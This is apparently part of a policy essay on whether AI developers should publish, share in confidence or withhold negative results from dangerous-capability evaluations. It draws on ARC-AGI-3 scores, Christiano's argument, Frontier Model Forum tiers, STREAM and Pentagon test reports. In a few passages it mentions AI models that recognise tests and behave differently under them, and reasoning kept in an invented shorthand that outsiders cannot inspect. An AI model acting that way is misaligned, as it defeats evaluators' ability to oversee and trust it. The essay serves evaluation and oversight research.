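The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in about six months. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC Prize's standard harness, which gives every developer's model the same minimal set-up. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the same harness in September 2026.

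Astra scored 99.9% on a second harness, which uses OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's memory. Much of the press, including TNW by its own admission, compared that figure with Sol's 7.8%, but the two numbers come from different tests.

The other example is closer to real harm. AISI runs a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. An earlier model completed 16 steps on average. In April 2026, AISI reported that a newer model had completed all 32 in 3 of its 10 attempts. With only 10 attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Still, a reader who had concluded from the earlier average that models could get only halfway would have been wrong by that April.

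These figures show how quickly models improved, but they are not evidence that publication caused that speed. The foundation's first benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, suggests that publicity alone is not enough to produce fast progress. It was published in 2019, and the team that won a prize competition the next year scored about 20%. In 2024 the best competition score was still only 53.5%. *ARC-AGI-3* credits the later breakthrough to models that reason at length before answering, which also helped with many other tasks. Comparing results on the public and private games would not show whether publication helped, because the foundation made the public games easier. An evaluator could get a better answer by publishing its diagnoses for a random half of the failed tasks and checking whether models overcame those sooner.

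A limit can be useful to a hostile reader even if it expires this quickly. He might be choosing between a 10-week route that relies on the model and a 30-week route that does not. If the model cannot do the task today, the 30-week route is still quicker unless a capable model appears within 20 weeks. The limit on ARC-AGI-3 lasted longer than that. If a capable model had arrived after 12 weeks, choosing the 30-week route because of the published failure would have taken him eight weeks longer than waiting.

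### How long withholding a limit can work

Hostile readers will eventually be able to run models as good as today's best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months. Zhang cites a longer estimate of six months to a year.

Suppose a developer releases a closed model without disclosing that it fails at a certain task. Four months later, a skilled group can download an open-weight model of similar overall ability, remove its safeguards and try the task. If that model also fails, the group has a fair idea of what the closed one could do. Withholding the result has delayed this discovery by about four months, or up to a year on the older estimate. Had the developer published the result, the group would mainly have learned sooner not to wait for an open-weight equivalent, because that would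 probably fail too.

Keeping such a result secret permanently is hard to justify, because a delay of a few months would give nearly the same protection against a group that can run its own tests, and outside researchers would eventually get the result.

But the four-month lag is an average over many kinds of task, and the lag on a particular dangerous skill could be longer or shorter. Two models with the same overall ability may also fail at different things. And having an open-weight model does not give anyone the results of a trial as expensive as Hong and colleagues'.

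The lag matters even less if the closed model is part of a defence. An attacker wants to know what that model fails to notice, and this stays useful for as long as the model is in service, whatever open-weight models can do by then. For rival developers, though, four months is too long an estimate. They can buy access to the model on the day of release, so withholding results gives little protection after that.

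### Christiano's case for sharing anyway

Paul Christiano, who helped set up the evaluation team that became METR, has given the most detailed defence of publishing despite these pressures. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (Christiano, 2023), he argued that evaluators should publish both what models can do and where they fail, including detailed discussions of the strengths and weaknesses of agents, which are systems that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks. He accepted that this could speed up AI development by attracting investment and giving researchers ideas, but argued that the benefits are much larger. His argument has five main premises, some of which have been tested by events in 2025 and 2026.

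**Underestimating models is dangerous.** Christiano thought that developers who underestimate a model will take too few precautions, and that governments react mainly to what models can visibly do. He guessed that a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent. Nobody has measured this effect, but the mechanism looks sound. For example, companies added safeguards in 2025 after inconclusive biology tests. He also warned against assuming that models cannot tell tests from real use, and the findings of Bengio and colleagues have made that assumption less safe.

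A negative result improves understanding of a model when the limit it reports is well supported, but a false limit makes people underestimate the model, which is what Christiano wanted to prevent. A low score has the same effect when it is low because the harness discarded the model's reasoning.

One view is that published evaluations mostly inform outsiders, because the people driving progress work with models every day and already have a good sense of their limits. The OpenAI episode is a small counterexample, since the developer's own staff learned something from an outside analysis of their model. But the episode concerned the settings of a test, and a single case is little evidence of how often this happens.

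**Progress does not depend much on detailed knowledge of limits.** Christiano credited recent advances mainly to larger scale and greater efficiency, and he thought that good ideas would turn up anyway. Within two months of GPT-3's release, for instance, several people had independently thought of prompting a model to reason step by step. ARC-AGI-1 partly supports him, since years of publicity about models' failure on it did not produce a quick solution. But it fits his emphasis on scale less well. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, models without extended reasoning still did poorly on it in March 2026, however much training they had received.

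If researchers make the easy improvements to agents today, progress will be slower later, when models are more dangerous, because those improvements will already have been made. Christiano guessed that one day of acceleration now would slow later progress by half a day, and that a later day would be worth about twice as much because people would understand the risks better. On those numbers, the gain and loss cancel out. His range for the later slowdown was 0 to 0.9 days, so the net effect for society could be anywhere from losing a full day to gaining the equivalent of 0.8 of a day.

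This premise remains untested because nobody can observe what would have happened without the acceleration. Christiano expected time back because agents had received little investment, and he noted that the effect should be weak or even negative in areas that already attract a lot of it. Coding agents have since become successful products, so someone applying his reasoning today should expect less time back than he did.

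Christiano thought agents built from language models were comparatively safe because he expected them to work through steps that people can read and check, so he was not very worried about speeding them up. GPT-6 Astra's results cast some doubt on this, though they come from a single benchmark. The model scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which carried forward only its visible notes, and 99.9% on one that preserved its hidden reasoning from turn to turn. Outsiders could not fully inspect the set-up that performed best, although OpenAI may be able to see more. Even the visible notes were in a dense shorthand that the model had invented.

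Christiano's "wild guess" was that sharing information about capabilities does 5 to 10 times as much good as the resulting acceleration does harm. He did not claim that his argument was complete or convincing. The first premise, which accounts for most of the benefit, has held up best. Acceleration looked almost harmless because of two other premises, that the lost time would be regained later and that agents would be readable, and both are weaker than they were in 2023. That may justify a lower ratio, but the estimated harm would have to increase greatly to bring it down to one.

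Christiano's guess is also narrower than the question of what evaluators should publish. He was mostly concerned with AI systems escaping human control, and the only harm in his ratio is faster progress, so it leaves out the weeks that a published limit might save a criminal.

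## Whether inability should be reported more openly than ability

Christiano wanted evaluators to publish successes and failures alike. The Frontier Model Forum reports that "some experts", whom it does not name, instead think a developer that claims its model lacks a dangerous capability should disclose more about its tests than one that has found the capability. The Forum adds that once a model has crossed a capability threshold, researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish little beyond the overall level of risk.

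The argument for more openness about inability has three premises:

1. Developers use inability claims to justify releasing models.
2. Outsiders cannot check such a claim unless they know how the evaluators tested the model and what they found.
3. Details about a capability that a model lacks give little help to anyone who wants to misuse it.

The first two premises explain why disclosure would be valuable, and the third explains why it would be cheap.

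### Claims that justify a release

Barnett and Thiergart observe that safety arguments often rest on the assumption that a model probably cannot cause harm with a capability it does not show in tests. If that assumption is wrong, a developer relying on it may release a dangerous model without the necessary safeguards. A developer that wrongly finds a danger will usually add unnecessary safeguards, which is a smaller mistake. This difference is a good reason to demand better evidence for inability than for ability.

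The claim that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability matters most for open-weight models. The developer cannot take back downloaded copies, and users can remove the safeguards, so the model's own limits may be the only protection left. The claim applies less often to the most capable closed models, because several developers now say they cannot rule out dangerous abilities and rely on safeguards instead. Outsiders also need evidence that those safeguards work.

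The premise supports openness about any claim a release depends on, and it gives no reason to tell the public less about a model that can do something dangerous. The Forum's rule for reporting dangerous capabilities can therefore be justified only by information hazards. If developers applied that rule broadly, they would disclose the least about the highest-stakes releases.

Meta's safety reporting on its Llama 3.1 model illustrates the second premise. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, which compared developers' safety reporting in early 2025, criticises Meta for offering only the vague statement that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". Readers cannot tell from this which tasks Meta tested, how many people took part, or how large an effect Meta would have called meaningful. OpenAI, by contrast, had published its o1 model's scores on dangerous tasks both with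 and without safeguards.

A success needs much less explanation than a failure, because even a single transcript can show that a model is capable. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that readers of model reports cannot always tell whether a low score reflects the model's limits or weak elicitation. This is probably the best argument for treating the two kinds of result differently.

The second premise shows that someone independent has to see the details, but the whole public does not need to. A trusted reviewer could examine them in confidence and publish an attestation. Even full publication would not always be enough, because a test may have used a private version of the model that outsiders cannot run.

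### When the missing capability turns up

The third premise is the weakest. The Forum's experts reason that the evaluator has already checked that the capability is absent. But the check may have been wrong, may have found most of the capability present, or may go out of date.

Suppose an evaluator reports that a model cannot teach beginners to shape croissants, and publishes the 200 test questions with full answers, the prompts, and the software that let the model examine photographs of dough. The result is a false negative because the evaluator set the token budget too low. Anyone who ran the published set-up with a larger token budget could get good advice. Even if the result were correct, a stronger model might come out six months later. People could then train it on the questions and answers, and the software might work better with it than with the old model.

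Supporters of openness can reply that the danger came from the test materials, not the result. The evaluator could have published the token budget, the number of attempts and the detection rate while keeping the questions and software private. The Forum already advises evaluators to keep private datasets out of public reports whatever the result. Publishing the budget might also have let another researcher spot the false negative. Attackers would have learned from it to try a larger budget, but most would think of that anyway.

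An accurate report of inability can also help an adversary. Suppose a model can explain how to mix, fold, prove and bake dough but not how to shape it. The evaluator can truthfully report that the model cannot guide a beginner through the whole task, but most of the detail behind that claim describes what the model can do. A user might supply the missing step by pasting a baker's instructions into the prompt, without hiring a baker. Barnett and Thiergart raise a similar problem. When a model is partly competent at several component skills, evaluators find it hard to predict whether it could learn the missing ones from material in its prompt.

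The evaluator could publish only the overall failure and show the step-by-step results to trusted reviewers. But then honest readers couldn't tell a model that fails one step from a model that fails four, and the first is much closer to being dangerous. Publishing the number of failed steps without naming them would be a reasonable compromise. If the model fails only one step, the developer should probably treat it as close to the threshold instead of calling the result an inability. The case for extra openness is stronger when the model fails by a wide margin.

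A model can also gain a capability after release without anyone having made a mistake. Users build better tools, or the developer updates the model, and nobody can withdraw details that seemed harmless when published. For vulnerabilities in particular models, the Forum suggests sharing them more widely once the developer has fixed them, or after a set period such as 12 months. This makes sense because a fixed vulnerability is less useful to attackers. But test materials for a missing capability may become more useful as models improve, so materials released because of today's result could later help attackers.

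Before publishing a detail, evaluators can ask whether it would still be safe to publish if the next model passed the test. The number of attempts would be, but a full set of dangerous questions and answers would not. *STREAM* asks developers to predict how models will perform in the near future, which would help evaluators answer this question. A model capable of using old test materials could plausibly write its own ordinary questions, so withholding those may achieve little. It is less likely to be able to produce the kind of answers that specialists had to check in a laboratory.

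These replies support a narrower version of the third premise. Details about how thoroughly the evaluators searched are usually safe to publish, and outsiders need them to judge a claim of inability. However, the content of a dangerous test remains unsafe to publish even if one model failed it.

### What goes missing when negative results stay private

A cautious developer might avoid these problems by publishing only its conclusion or nothing at all, but this would make selective reporting easier. According to *STREAM*, some companies have tested several variants of a model to get better scores on ordinary benchmarks, and others have compared their models with rivals' outdated scores. The paper treats similar behaviour with safety results as a future possibility.

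In a safety test, a low score looks better than a high one. Suppose a model's score varies from run to run around an average of 70%, with a standard deviation of five points, and the capability threshold is also 70%. The lowest of five runs will average about 64%. A developer that published only that run would appear to have a margin of about six points when it had none. Readers could notice this only if they knew about the other four runs.

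Unpublished negative results can also distort the record without any dishonesty. Suppose researchers run 100 uplift studies on baking, and the model helps in 20 of them. Each study has an 80% chance of detecting real help and a 5% chance of a false alarm. On average, 16 studies will correctly find that the model helps and four will wrongly find that it does, so 20 of the 100 report an effect. If the researchers publish all of those but only a quarter of the other 80, half of the published studies will report an effect, even though the model helped in only one in five of the studies they ran.

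A published record that omits models' failures at dangerous tasks would alarm regulators more than the evidence justifies. It would also create an attention hazard by making models look more useful to would-be attackers than they are. Publishing the failures could deter some of those attackers.

Published evaluations may overrepresent findings of either ability or inability. An academic may find a striking danger easier to publish than a null result, whereas a developer may prefer to publish reassuring results. Medical researchers call the general problem publication bias. No study appears to have measured it in tests of dangerous AI capabilities, so its size and even its direction are guesses.

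Third, withholding inability results can waste other researchers' work. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, far fewer novices finished the core tasks than the researchers had planned for. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as they had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate they saw without a model. Because they published their completion rates, the next team can choose its sample size accordingly. Otherwise, another team could easily have spent months running a trial that was just as underpowered.

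Researchers in other sciences have reduced these problems by registering studies before running them, which makes a missing result noticeable. *STREAM* covers whether a developer stated in advance what evidence would prove its conclusions wrong. Evaluators could also register tests for dangerous capabilities, although a public register would need to describe them broadly to avoid advertising unusual threats.

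### Vioxx and Volkswagen

*STREAM* supports its case for transparency with examples of companies that misled people about safety. In the early 2000s, the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug came off the market, exposing many patients to a substantial risk of heart problems. Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests by installing software in its diesel cars that detected laboratory tests and reduced pollution during them. It later had to recall the cars.

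Fuller publication would have helped in the Merck case, because Merck had relevant data that other people did not. With Volkswagen, a more detailed account of the official test would have changed little, because the cars did pass it. Independent researchers exposed the problem by measuring exhaust on the road. The nearest AI equivalent is a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. A long methods section would not reveal that behaviour, so evaluators would need enough access to test the model in other ways.

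Merck and Volkswagen hid problems they knew about, but an AI developer that wrongly reports that its model lacks a capability may believe the claim because its own evaluators failed to elicit it. Disclosure would still help, but mainly by letting others find an honest mistake.

Secrecy also had no security benefit in either case. Nobody could have used Merck's data on heart problems to plan an attack, so publishing it would have helped patients without endangering the public. Publishing details of a dangerous-capability test can be hazardous, so an honest AI developer has a reason to withhold some of them. A dishonest developer can also use this hazard as an excuse for secrecy, which Merck could not do.

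A misused AI model may also harm people who never used it. The risk of Vioxx fell on the patients who took it, and doctors could look for a pattern among them, but a rare and very serious AI attack might come without earlier cases as a warning. Merck could stop selling its drug and Volkswagen could recall its cars, but nobody can recall an open-weight model. These differences make it more important to check a claim that a model cannot do something before release.

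### The Pentagon's weapons-testing reports

The US Defense Department has spent years arguing with its critics about whether security justifies hiding test failures. Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam. The office independently assesses whether weapons work under realistic conditions, and the law requires an unclassified annual report.

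In December 2021, Raymond O'Toole, then acting director of the Pentagon's weapons testing office, announced that its next report would come in two editions, one of them restricted. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon tester to restrict info on weapons programs, raising transparency concerns* (2021) quotes his reason, to give Congress and the Secretary of Defense details "that shouldn't wind up in our adversaries' hands". The restricted edition would contain "controlled unclassified information", a label for material that is not secret but that the government does not release freely. O'Toole said the Pentagon's lawyers thought this was legal, but he conceded that Congress would not think it met the spirit of the law. He also said the armed services, whose weapons the office tests, would decide which information to label.

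The public edition came out on 27 January 2022, according to Inside Defense. The Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, obtained the controlled edition, which allowed a comparison of the two. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon restricted known info about F-35 in controversial ‘controlled’ tester report* (2022) found controlled information on 58 weapons programmes. The public edition had notes about missing material for only 22 of them, so readers were not warned about the other 36.

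The comparison was most revealing for the F-35 fighter. The public edition left out the number of known deficiencies and most of the figures on how often the aircraft were ready to fly. Inside Defense reported that the restricted edition put the fleet's average availability at 61%, below the Pentagon's own goal. Earlier public reports had included the same kinds of figures, and officials had already discussed in congressional hearings the engine shortage behind some of the problems. Dan Grazier, an analyst at POGO, agreed that the government should keep some facts secret, such as details of the jet's radar signature and its weaknesses to cyber attack. He argued that the missing passages contained nothing of that kind and were merely embarrassing to the Pentagon and its contractors. Senator Elizabeth Warren warned that the restriction would be "abused to avoid disclosure of failures in our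 major weapons programs".

The evidence only partly supports the charge that the services were hiding failures. Much of the missing F-35 material concerned poor performance. But the services also restricted the list of weapons the jet can carry, which was not embarrassing and which anyone could find online. A clumsy labelling rule explains that restriction better. Whatever the motive, the public learned less about how badly some weapons were performing, and the organisations responsible for those weapons chose what to leave out.

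The office went back to a single public report in January 2023. In DOT&E's *FY 2022 Annual Report* (2023), its new director, Nickolas Guertin, wrote that he had consulted Congress and that one report complied with the spirit and the letter of the law. He nevertheless defended the two editions, saying they had allowed the office to be more open with Congress. The offices that run the weapons programmes still decided how information about those programmes was classified.

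The Pentagon's 2023 weapon test report disclosed problems with augmented-reality goggles for soldiers. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon’s annual weapon test report reverses classification, details major program challenges* (2023), most of the soldiers who tried them reported at least one physical symptom, such as headaches or nausea, and soldiers did better in simulated missions with their existing equipment. The testers also complained of poor performance in low light. An enemy might like to know about that weakness, but the Pentagon published it anyway. Publication also puts pressure on the Army and its contractor to fix the goggles.

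The dispute resumed on a larger scale on 30 July 2026, when the office restricted access to 25 years of its unclassified annual reports. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026), the Pentagon feared that adversaries could use AI to "compile disparate, unclassified data points into highly detailed vulnerability profiles". It had briefly taken the reports down once before, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, though news organisations could still get printed copies.

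Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected in a letter dated 12 August (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). They pointed out that all the reports were unclassified and wrote that the removal appeared to be an attempt to avoid disclosure. POGO added that another law requires the Pentagon to post such reports online. On 17 August, it found that only the links had gone and that anyone who had the files' addresses could still open them on the Pentagon's website. POGO posted links on its own site to all the files it could find. At the end of August, Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) still described the collection as restricted to holders of a Defense Department access card.

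The Pentagon's reason is a version of the old argument that harmless facts can become harmful when combined. AI has made this argument more persuasive because software can now compare thousands of pages quickly. It might justify more care with future reports, but it is a poor reason to remove old ones. A foreign government that wanted the collection needed to save only one report a year, and it could still download copies in August. Journalists and the public are much less likely to have saved their own.

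The removal also followed cuts in which the office lost 96 of its 126 authorised civilian posts. Critics see both as part of an effort to weaken oversight. The timing fits that explanation but does not prove that the security concern was insincere.

A failed weapon test embarrasses the weapon's developer, but an AI developer usually wants people to know when its model fails a test of a dangerous capability. The AI developer is more likely to be embarrassed by the evidence behind its claim that the model lacks the capability, such as 30 attempts where 300 were needed, a small token budget, or no check that the test could detect the capability. It could withhold these details as an information hazard, and readers would have trouble telling whether it was protecting the public or its own reputation.

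Developers also have more control than the armed services did, because a developer often runs the test, writes the report and decides what to remove. The Pentagon's testers were at least formally independent of the people who built the weapons. The F-35 comparison suggests that a reviewer could check a developer's reasons by asking whether the withheld facts were already public, whether they would help someone carry out an attack, and whether the developer had also withheld similar facts that made it look good. To answer these questions, the reviewer would need both versions of the report. In 2022, the two versions could be compared only because a watchdog obtained the restricted one.

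## What reporting guidelines say to publish, share in confidence and withhold

Two sets of voluntary guidelines suggest which details developers should publish about dangerous-capability tests and who should see the rest. The Frontier Model Forum released its reporting tiers for biological evaluations in March 2025. Researchers at GovAI, METR, SecureBio and elsewhere proposed *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemistry and biology benchmarks, in August 2025. The guidelines overlap on much of what the public should see but differ on elicitation, which readers need to understand before they can judge a negative result.

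### The Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum sorts 18 kinds of information into three tiers by who should see them. The public tier is for everyone. The middle tier is for trusted networks, which include government agencies, other developers, important vendors and trusted researchers. The private tier is for people responsible for guarding against a model's risks, usually at the developer and sometimes in government. Some kinds of information may change tier depending on the result.

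| Tier | Information | Reason for the placement |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Research question and scientific domain | They show what the test covered without sensitive detail |
| Public | General methods, and full methods for public benchmarks | Outside experts can assess the results |
| Public | Participants' expertise and training | Readers can look for bias and judge validity |
| Public | Models tested* | Other researchers can interpret or repeat the test |
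| Public | Example tasks* | They make the results concrete and help other evaluators |
| Public | Method of analysis* | Readers can judge how credible the numbers are |
| Public | Main findings*, and full results on public benchmarks | They support trust in safety claims |
| Public | Limitations | They help to prevent misreading |
| Trusted networks | Full threat models* | Experts need to discuss them, but wide circulation could create hazards |
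| Trusted networks | In-depth methods | They may include hazardous or commercially sensitive material |
| Trusted networks | Detailed analysis of results* | Experts can improve the methods, but some results are hazardous |
| Trusted networks | Elicitation* | It helps others reproduce a result and may help people misuse a model |
| Private | Specific weaknesses of a model* | They could show an attacker how to exploit it |
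| Private | Data used to train a model for a biological test | It creates risks of misuse and attention, and may be a trade secret |
| Private | Private datasets | Only a few people need them to make decisions |

Under these tiers, an evaluator whose model failed a test would publish the score, the general method and the study's limitations. The tiers are stricter about uplift studies, whose detailed methods should be shared only within trusted networks or kept private. Hong and colleagues described their laboratory trial more openly than the tiers recommend. Under the tiers, they could still have reported their completion rates and admitted that the trial was too small, but perhaps could not have described how they divided the tasks into steps.

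The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page describes an existing trusted network that covers "capabilities of concern", meaning those that could cause large-scale harm. The network may not cover negative results, because a model's failure on a test may not count as such a capability.

Eight of the 18 kinds of information have an asterisk because whether they are safe to publish depends on the evaluation's result. For example, evaluators should normally name the model they tested, but not if they found a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. The guidance is less clear about models that are already public. One passage supports naming them so that outside security experts can help, while another advises against publishing any serious weakness. According to footnotes, two more items can change after a sensitive result, when evaluators may withhold the exact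 branch of biology or describe the participants more vaguely. Some of the Forum's experts, however, want more openness about claims that a model cannot do something.

The Forum's experts disagreed about whether evaluators should publish their elicitation methods. Many wanted them published because a score is hard to interpret or reproduce without them. Others objected that these details could draw attention to dangerous capabilities and help people bring them out. Without a consensus, the Forum put even general descriptions in the middle tier. As a compromise, it suggests in a footnote that evaluators publish only the hours they spent on elicitation or broad principles, such as giving the model tools.

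The hours spent on elicitation are a poor measure of its quality. A team could spend 500 hours on prompts and still set the token budget too low, as an evaluator could easily have done with AISI's simulated cyber attack. A critic would learn more from the token budget and the number of attempts, and disclosing them would add little risk.

### What STREAM asks for

*STREAM* has 28 criteria in six groups. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing for each criterion that applies.

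| Group | Criteria | What readers should learn |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which capability and threat the test concerns, what its scores would mean, and one example question |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number and format of the questions, who wrote the answers and how grading worked |
| Elicitation | 3 | The model version, the active safeguards, and the prompting, tools and limits |
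| Performance | 3 | The scores, their uncertainty and the effect of changing the test conditions |
| Baselines | 5 | How well people or other models did, and under what conditions |
| Interpretation | 5 | The overall conclusion, what would have changed it, forecasts, time for review and disagreements |

The points measure only the quality of the reporting. A developer could meet every criterion with a badly designed test or a dangerous model, as long as the report gave readers enough information to see the problem.

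Many of the criteria help readers spot a capable model with a misleadingly low score. An answer key may be too strict, for instance by rejecting correct answers given in different units, so reports should describe who wrote and checked it. They should also give the number of questions the model refused, if any.

The format of the questions can also hide an improvement. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard. OpenAI's report on o3 showed no progress on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59% on a version that required only one right answer to each question. When the test's designers used their recommended version, which requires every right answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Scores on the easier version had probably reached a ceiling.

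A score can also look low because readers have nothing suitable to compare it with. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. Experts' scores from other sources showed that the model had beaten the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. Under *STREAM*, developers of less advanced models may compare them with a stronger model instead of with people. *STREAM* warns that this can create a ratchet. If every new model is "no more dangerous than" the last strong one, the actual danger can keep rising without any report showing it.

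The most useful criterion for inability claims covers which scores would rule a capability out. For full credit, developers have to state those scores, explain them and say whether they chose them before the test. In the standard's invented example, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test would be strong evidence that its model lacks expert laboratory skills. Science undergraduates score 60%, and the questions are probably much easier than real laboratory work, so a model that scores lower very likely lacks the skills. A higher score would be only weak evidence that the model has them, and the developer would test further.

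An easy test that covers the necessary skills is good at ruling a capability out but poor at confirming it. The passing score also matters, because a developer could set it so high that no current model would reach it. Readers can judge whether the score is reasonable only if the developer explains why it was chosen.

None of the three reports from spring 2025 gave an example question, full details of elicitation or the results that would have changed its conclusion. The reports predate the standard, but they left out the information readers most needed to judge a failure.

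### Attestation

*STREAM* lets developers withhold details that are too sensitive to publish if they show those details to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and print that party's statement in the report. The report then loses no points for the omission. The standard lists some details that are likely to be too sensitive, including certain elicitation methods, and leaves developers to decide about others.

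An attestation that the reviewer has seen the details is of little use on its own. It is much more useful if the reviewer also confirms that the evaluators made 300 attempts, used good tools and found the capability when they ran the same procedure on a model known to have it. These details address the main doubts about a negative result without describing the procedure.

The reviewer also has to be free to disagree. An organisation that depends on the developer for access to future models may hesitate to publish criticism, so an attestation would be more convincing if both sides agreed beforehand to publish the reviewer's statement whatever its conclusion. It would also be more convincing if the reviewer repeated part of the test, because a reviewer who only reads documents cannot confirm that the test happened as described.

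### Where the guidelines conflict

The two documents place the burden of proof differently. Under the tiers, developers should publish a detail only if they are highly confident that doing so is safe. Under the standard, they should publish it unless they have a good reason not to, and then someone independent should vouch for what is missing. This leads to four conflicts:

| Detail | Frontier Model Forum | *STREAM* |
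|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Full version for trusted networks | Public description of the attacker, the route to harm and the AI skills involved |
| Elicitation | At most, hours and broad principles in public | Public list of methods, with budgets and example prompts for full credit |
| Data for extra training | Private | Public description |
| Interpretation of results | Detailed version for trusted networks | Public account of how much each test counted and of any disagreements |

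The conflict over threat models is partly about wording. One of the standard's examples describes a small group of people with at most a science degree and about $15,000. The example also gives the group's goal and explains how AI might help, but most experts would probably not call that a fully specified threat model. A developer could publish something similar and share the detailed steps only within a trusted network.

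It is harder to decide how much to publish about elicitation. In another invented example in *STREAM*, a model's average score rises from 47.3% to 63.7% when the evaluators give it better software and a larger budget and take the best of five attempts. A regulator who saw only the lower score would underestimate the model, but publishing both would show attackers what kind of changes to make. The developer could publish the two scores with a broad reason for the difference and have an independent reviewer check the details.

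With attestation, a developer could usually follow both sets of guidelines. The exception is information in the private tier, such as the data for extra training, which the Forum would not share even with trusted networks. Showing that data to a research nonprofit would break the Forum's rule, so the reviewer might have to be a government agency. The tiers also have no equivalent of an attestation, so when a developer follows them, the public cannot tell whether anyone outside the company has seen the middle-tier details.

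The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page listed no revised version of the tiers in September 2026, and version 1 of the standard was still the latest in October 2025.

The Frontier Model Forum's list also had no reporting tiers for cyber evaluations. The closest document is its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), which mainly concerns setting thresholds, testing models and adding safeguards. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) shows how a developer could argue that its model lacks dangerous cyber capabilities. The developer identifies ways the model could cause harm, turns them into safer test tasks and connects the results to a claim about risk. The template does not settle how much of this argument developers should publish.

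*STREAM* says that extending its criteria to cyber would be relatively straightforward. Most of them would carry over, but elicitation might cause even more trouble than in biology. The Frontier Model Forum notes that evaluators give models different tools and software in cyber tests, which makes it difficult to compare developers' results. That is a reason to publish more about these tools, but software that helps a model break into a test network may also help it break into a real one, whereas someone with a good prompt for a biology test would still have to do all the laboratory work.

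### One failure reported in three ways

Suppose a developer tests its model on the croissant task by describing 100 different kitchens to it. Pastry chefs judge the plans that the model produces. The developer has decided to worry about a success rate of 10% or more. The model fails every time. A fully detailed report might read:

> We tested the model on 100 kitchens with its safeguards off. It had web search, a tool for reading photographs and 20 million tokens per kitchen. It never produced a usable plan. It got mixing, folding, proving and baking each right in at least 90 kitchens, but it never got shaping right. Performance stopped improving after 5 million tokens. We ran the same procedure 20 times on a reference model that has the skill and detected it 19 times. Five or more usable plans would have changed our conclusion. We attach our prompts, software, questions and answers.

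A coarser report with an attestation might read:

> The model failed our croissant test, scoring in the lowest of three bands that we chose before the test. The Bakery Institute has reviewed our questions, methods and results. It confirms that the test was large enough to rule out a success rate of 10%, that a larger token budget did not help, and that when a model has the skill, our procedure finds it at least 90% of the time.

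The developer could also publish only a bare verdict:

> The model has not crossed our croissant threshold.

| Version | What a critic can check | What a hostile reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Full detail | The statistics, the questions, the tools and, once the model is on sale, much of the result | The model fails only at shaping, and here is a set-up that handles the rest |
| Coarse verdict with attestation | Who reviewed the test, how independent they are and exactly what they confirmed | The model very probably cannot do the whole task |
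| Bare verdict | Almost nothing, unless someone else runs a similar test | The developer thinks that the model falls short |

The detailed version reveals by far the most. Someone who wanted to use the model anyway would know to hire a baker for the shaping and could copy the set-up for the other four steps. The other two versions leave out this information.

The attestation does less to hide whether the model is worth trying. In the example of the 10-week and 30-week routes, a reader tries the model first only if he gives it more than a one-in-three chance of working. If he starts at 80%, the full version lowers his estimate to about 17% and the attested version lowers it to 29% or less, so in both cases he gives up on the model. With the bare verdict, he has to guess how good the test was. If he thinks it would have found the skill half the time, his estimate is still 67%, and he tries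 the model. A statement that convinces a regulator will usually convince him too, because both want to know whether the failure is real.

The wording matters less if the reader had less trust in the model to begin with. If he starts at 40%, even the bare verdict lowers his estimate to 25%, and he gives up on the model in all three cases.

The attested version gives critics less information to check. If the tool for photographs had shrunk every picture until the dough was unrecognisable, an outside researcher with the full report might have noticed even if the Bakery Institute had missed it. The developer could reduce this problem by publishing the number of kitchens and the token budget, which reveal nothing about shaping.

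The attested version should also give the number of failed steps, since a regulator would otherwise not know that this model fails only one.

### Coarse bands, delays and rules fixed in advance

How much a score band hides depends on its range. If the threshold is 70% and the middle band runs from 40% to 69%, a model that scores 41% looks the same as one that scores 69%. A band from 60% to 79% would show that a model was close to the threshold but not which side it was on, unless the developer then announced new safeguards because the model had crossed it. Readers may also be able to narrow a band by using the model's other results. A reader who had predicted a score between 35% and 55% from those results could conclude from a published band of 40% to 69% that the score was probably between 40% and 55%.

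The Frontier Model Forum suggests delaying publication mainly for weaknesses that a developer has not yet fixed. Delay can also make a published limit less useful to an adversary. Suppose an adversary can choose between a 10-week route that relies on the model and a 30-week alternative. He gives the model a 40% chance of working and starts the 10-week route on the day of its release, but he won't know whether it has worked until he finishes. In week two, he reads about a failure that lowers his estimate to one in six. Carrying on would take another eight weeks, with a five-in-six chance of needing 30 more, for an average of 33 weeks, so he does better to switch to the 30-week route. If he reads the same report in week six, carrying on would take an average of 29 weeks, so he ignores it.

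In this example, a delay of just over five weeks makes the report useless to an adversary who started on release day, but one who starts after publication still saves the full five weeks. A delay therefore works best when most adversaries start early. Regulators and reviewers would need the details during the delay, because the developer would already have released the model by the time the details became public.

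Bands and delays, like redactions, can reveal the result if the developer chooses them after the test. The asterisks in the Forum's tiers create the same problem. If a report follows the tiers closely but does not name the model, an informed reader may suspect that the evaluators found a serious weakness.

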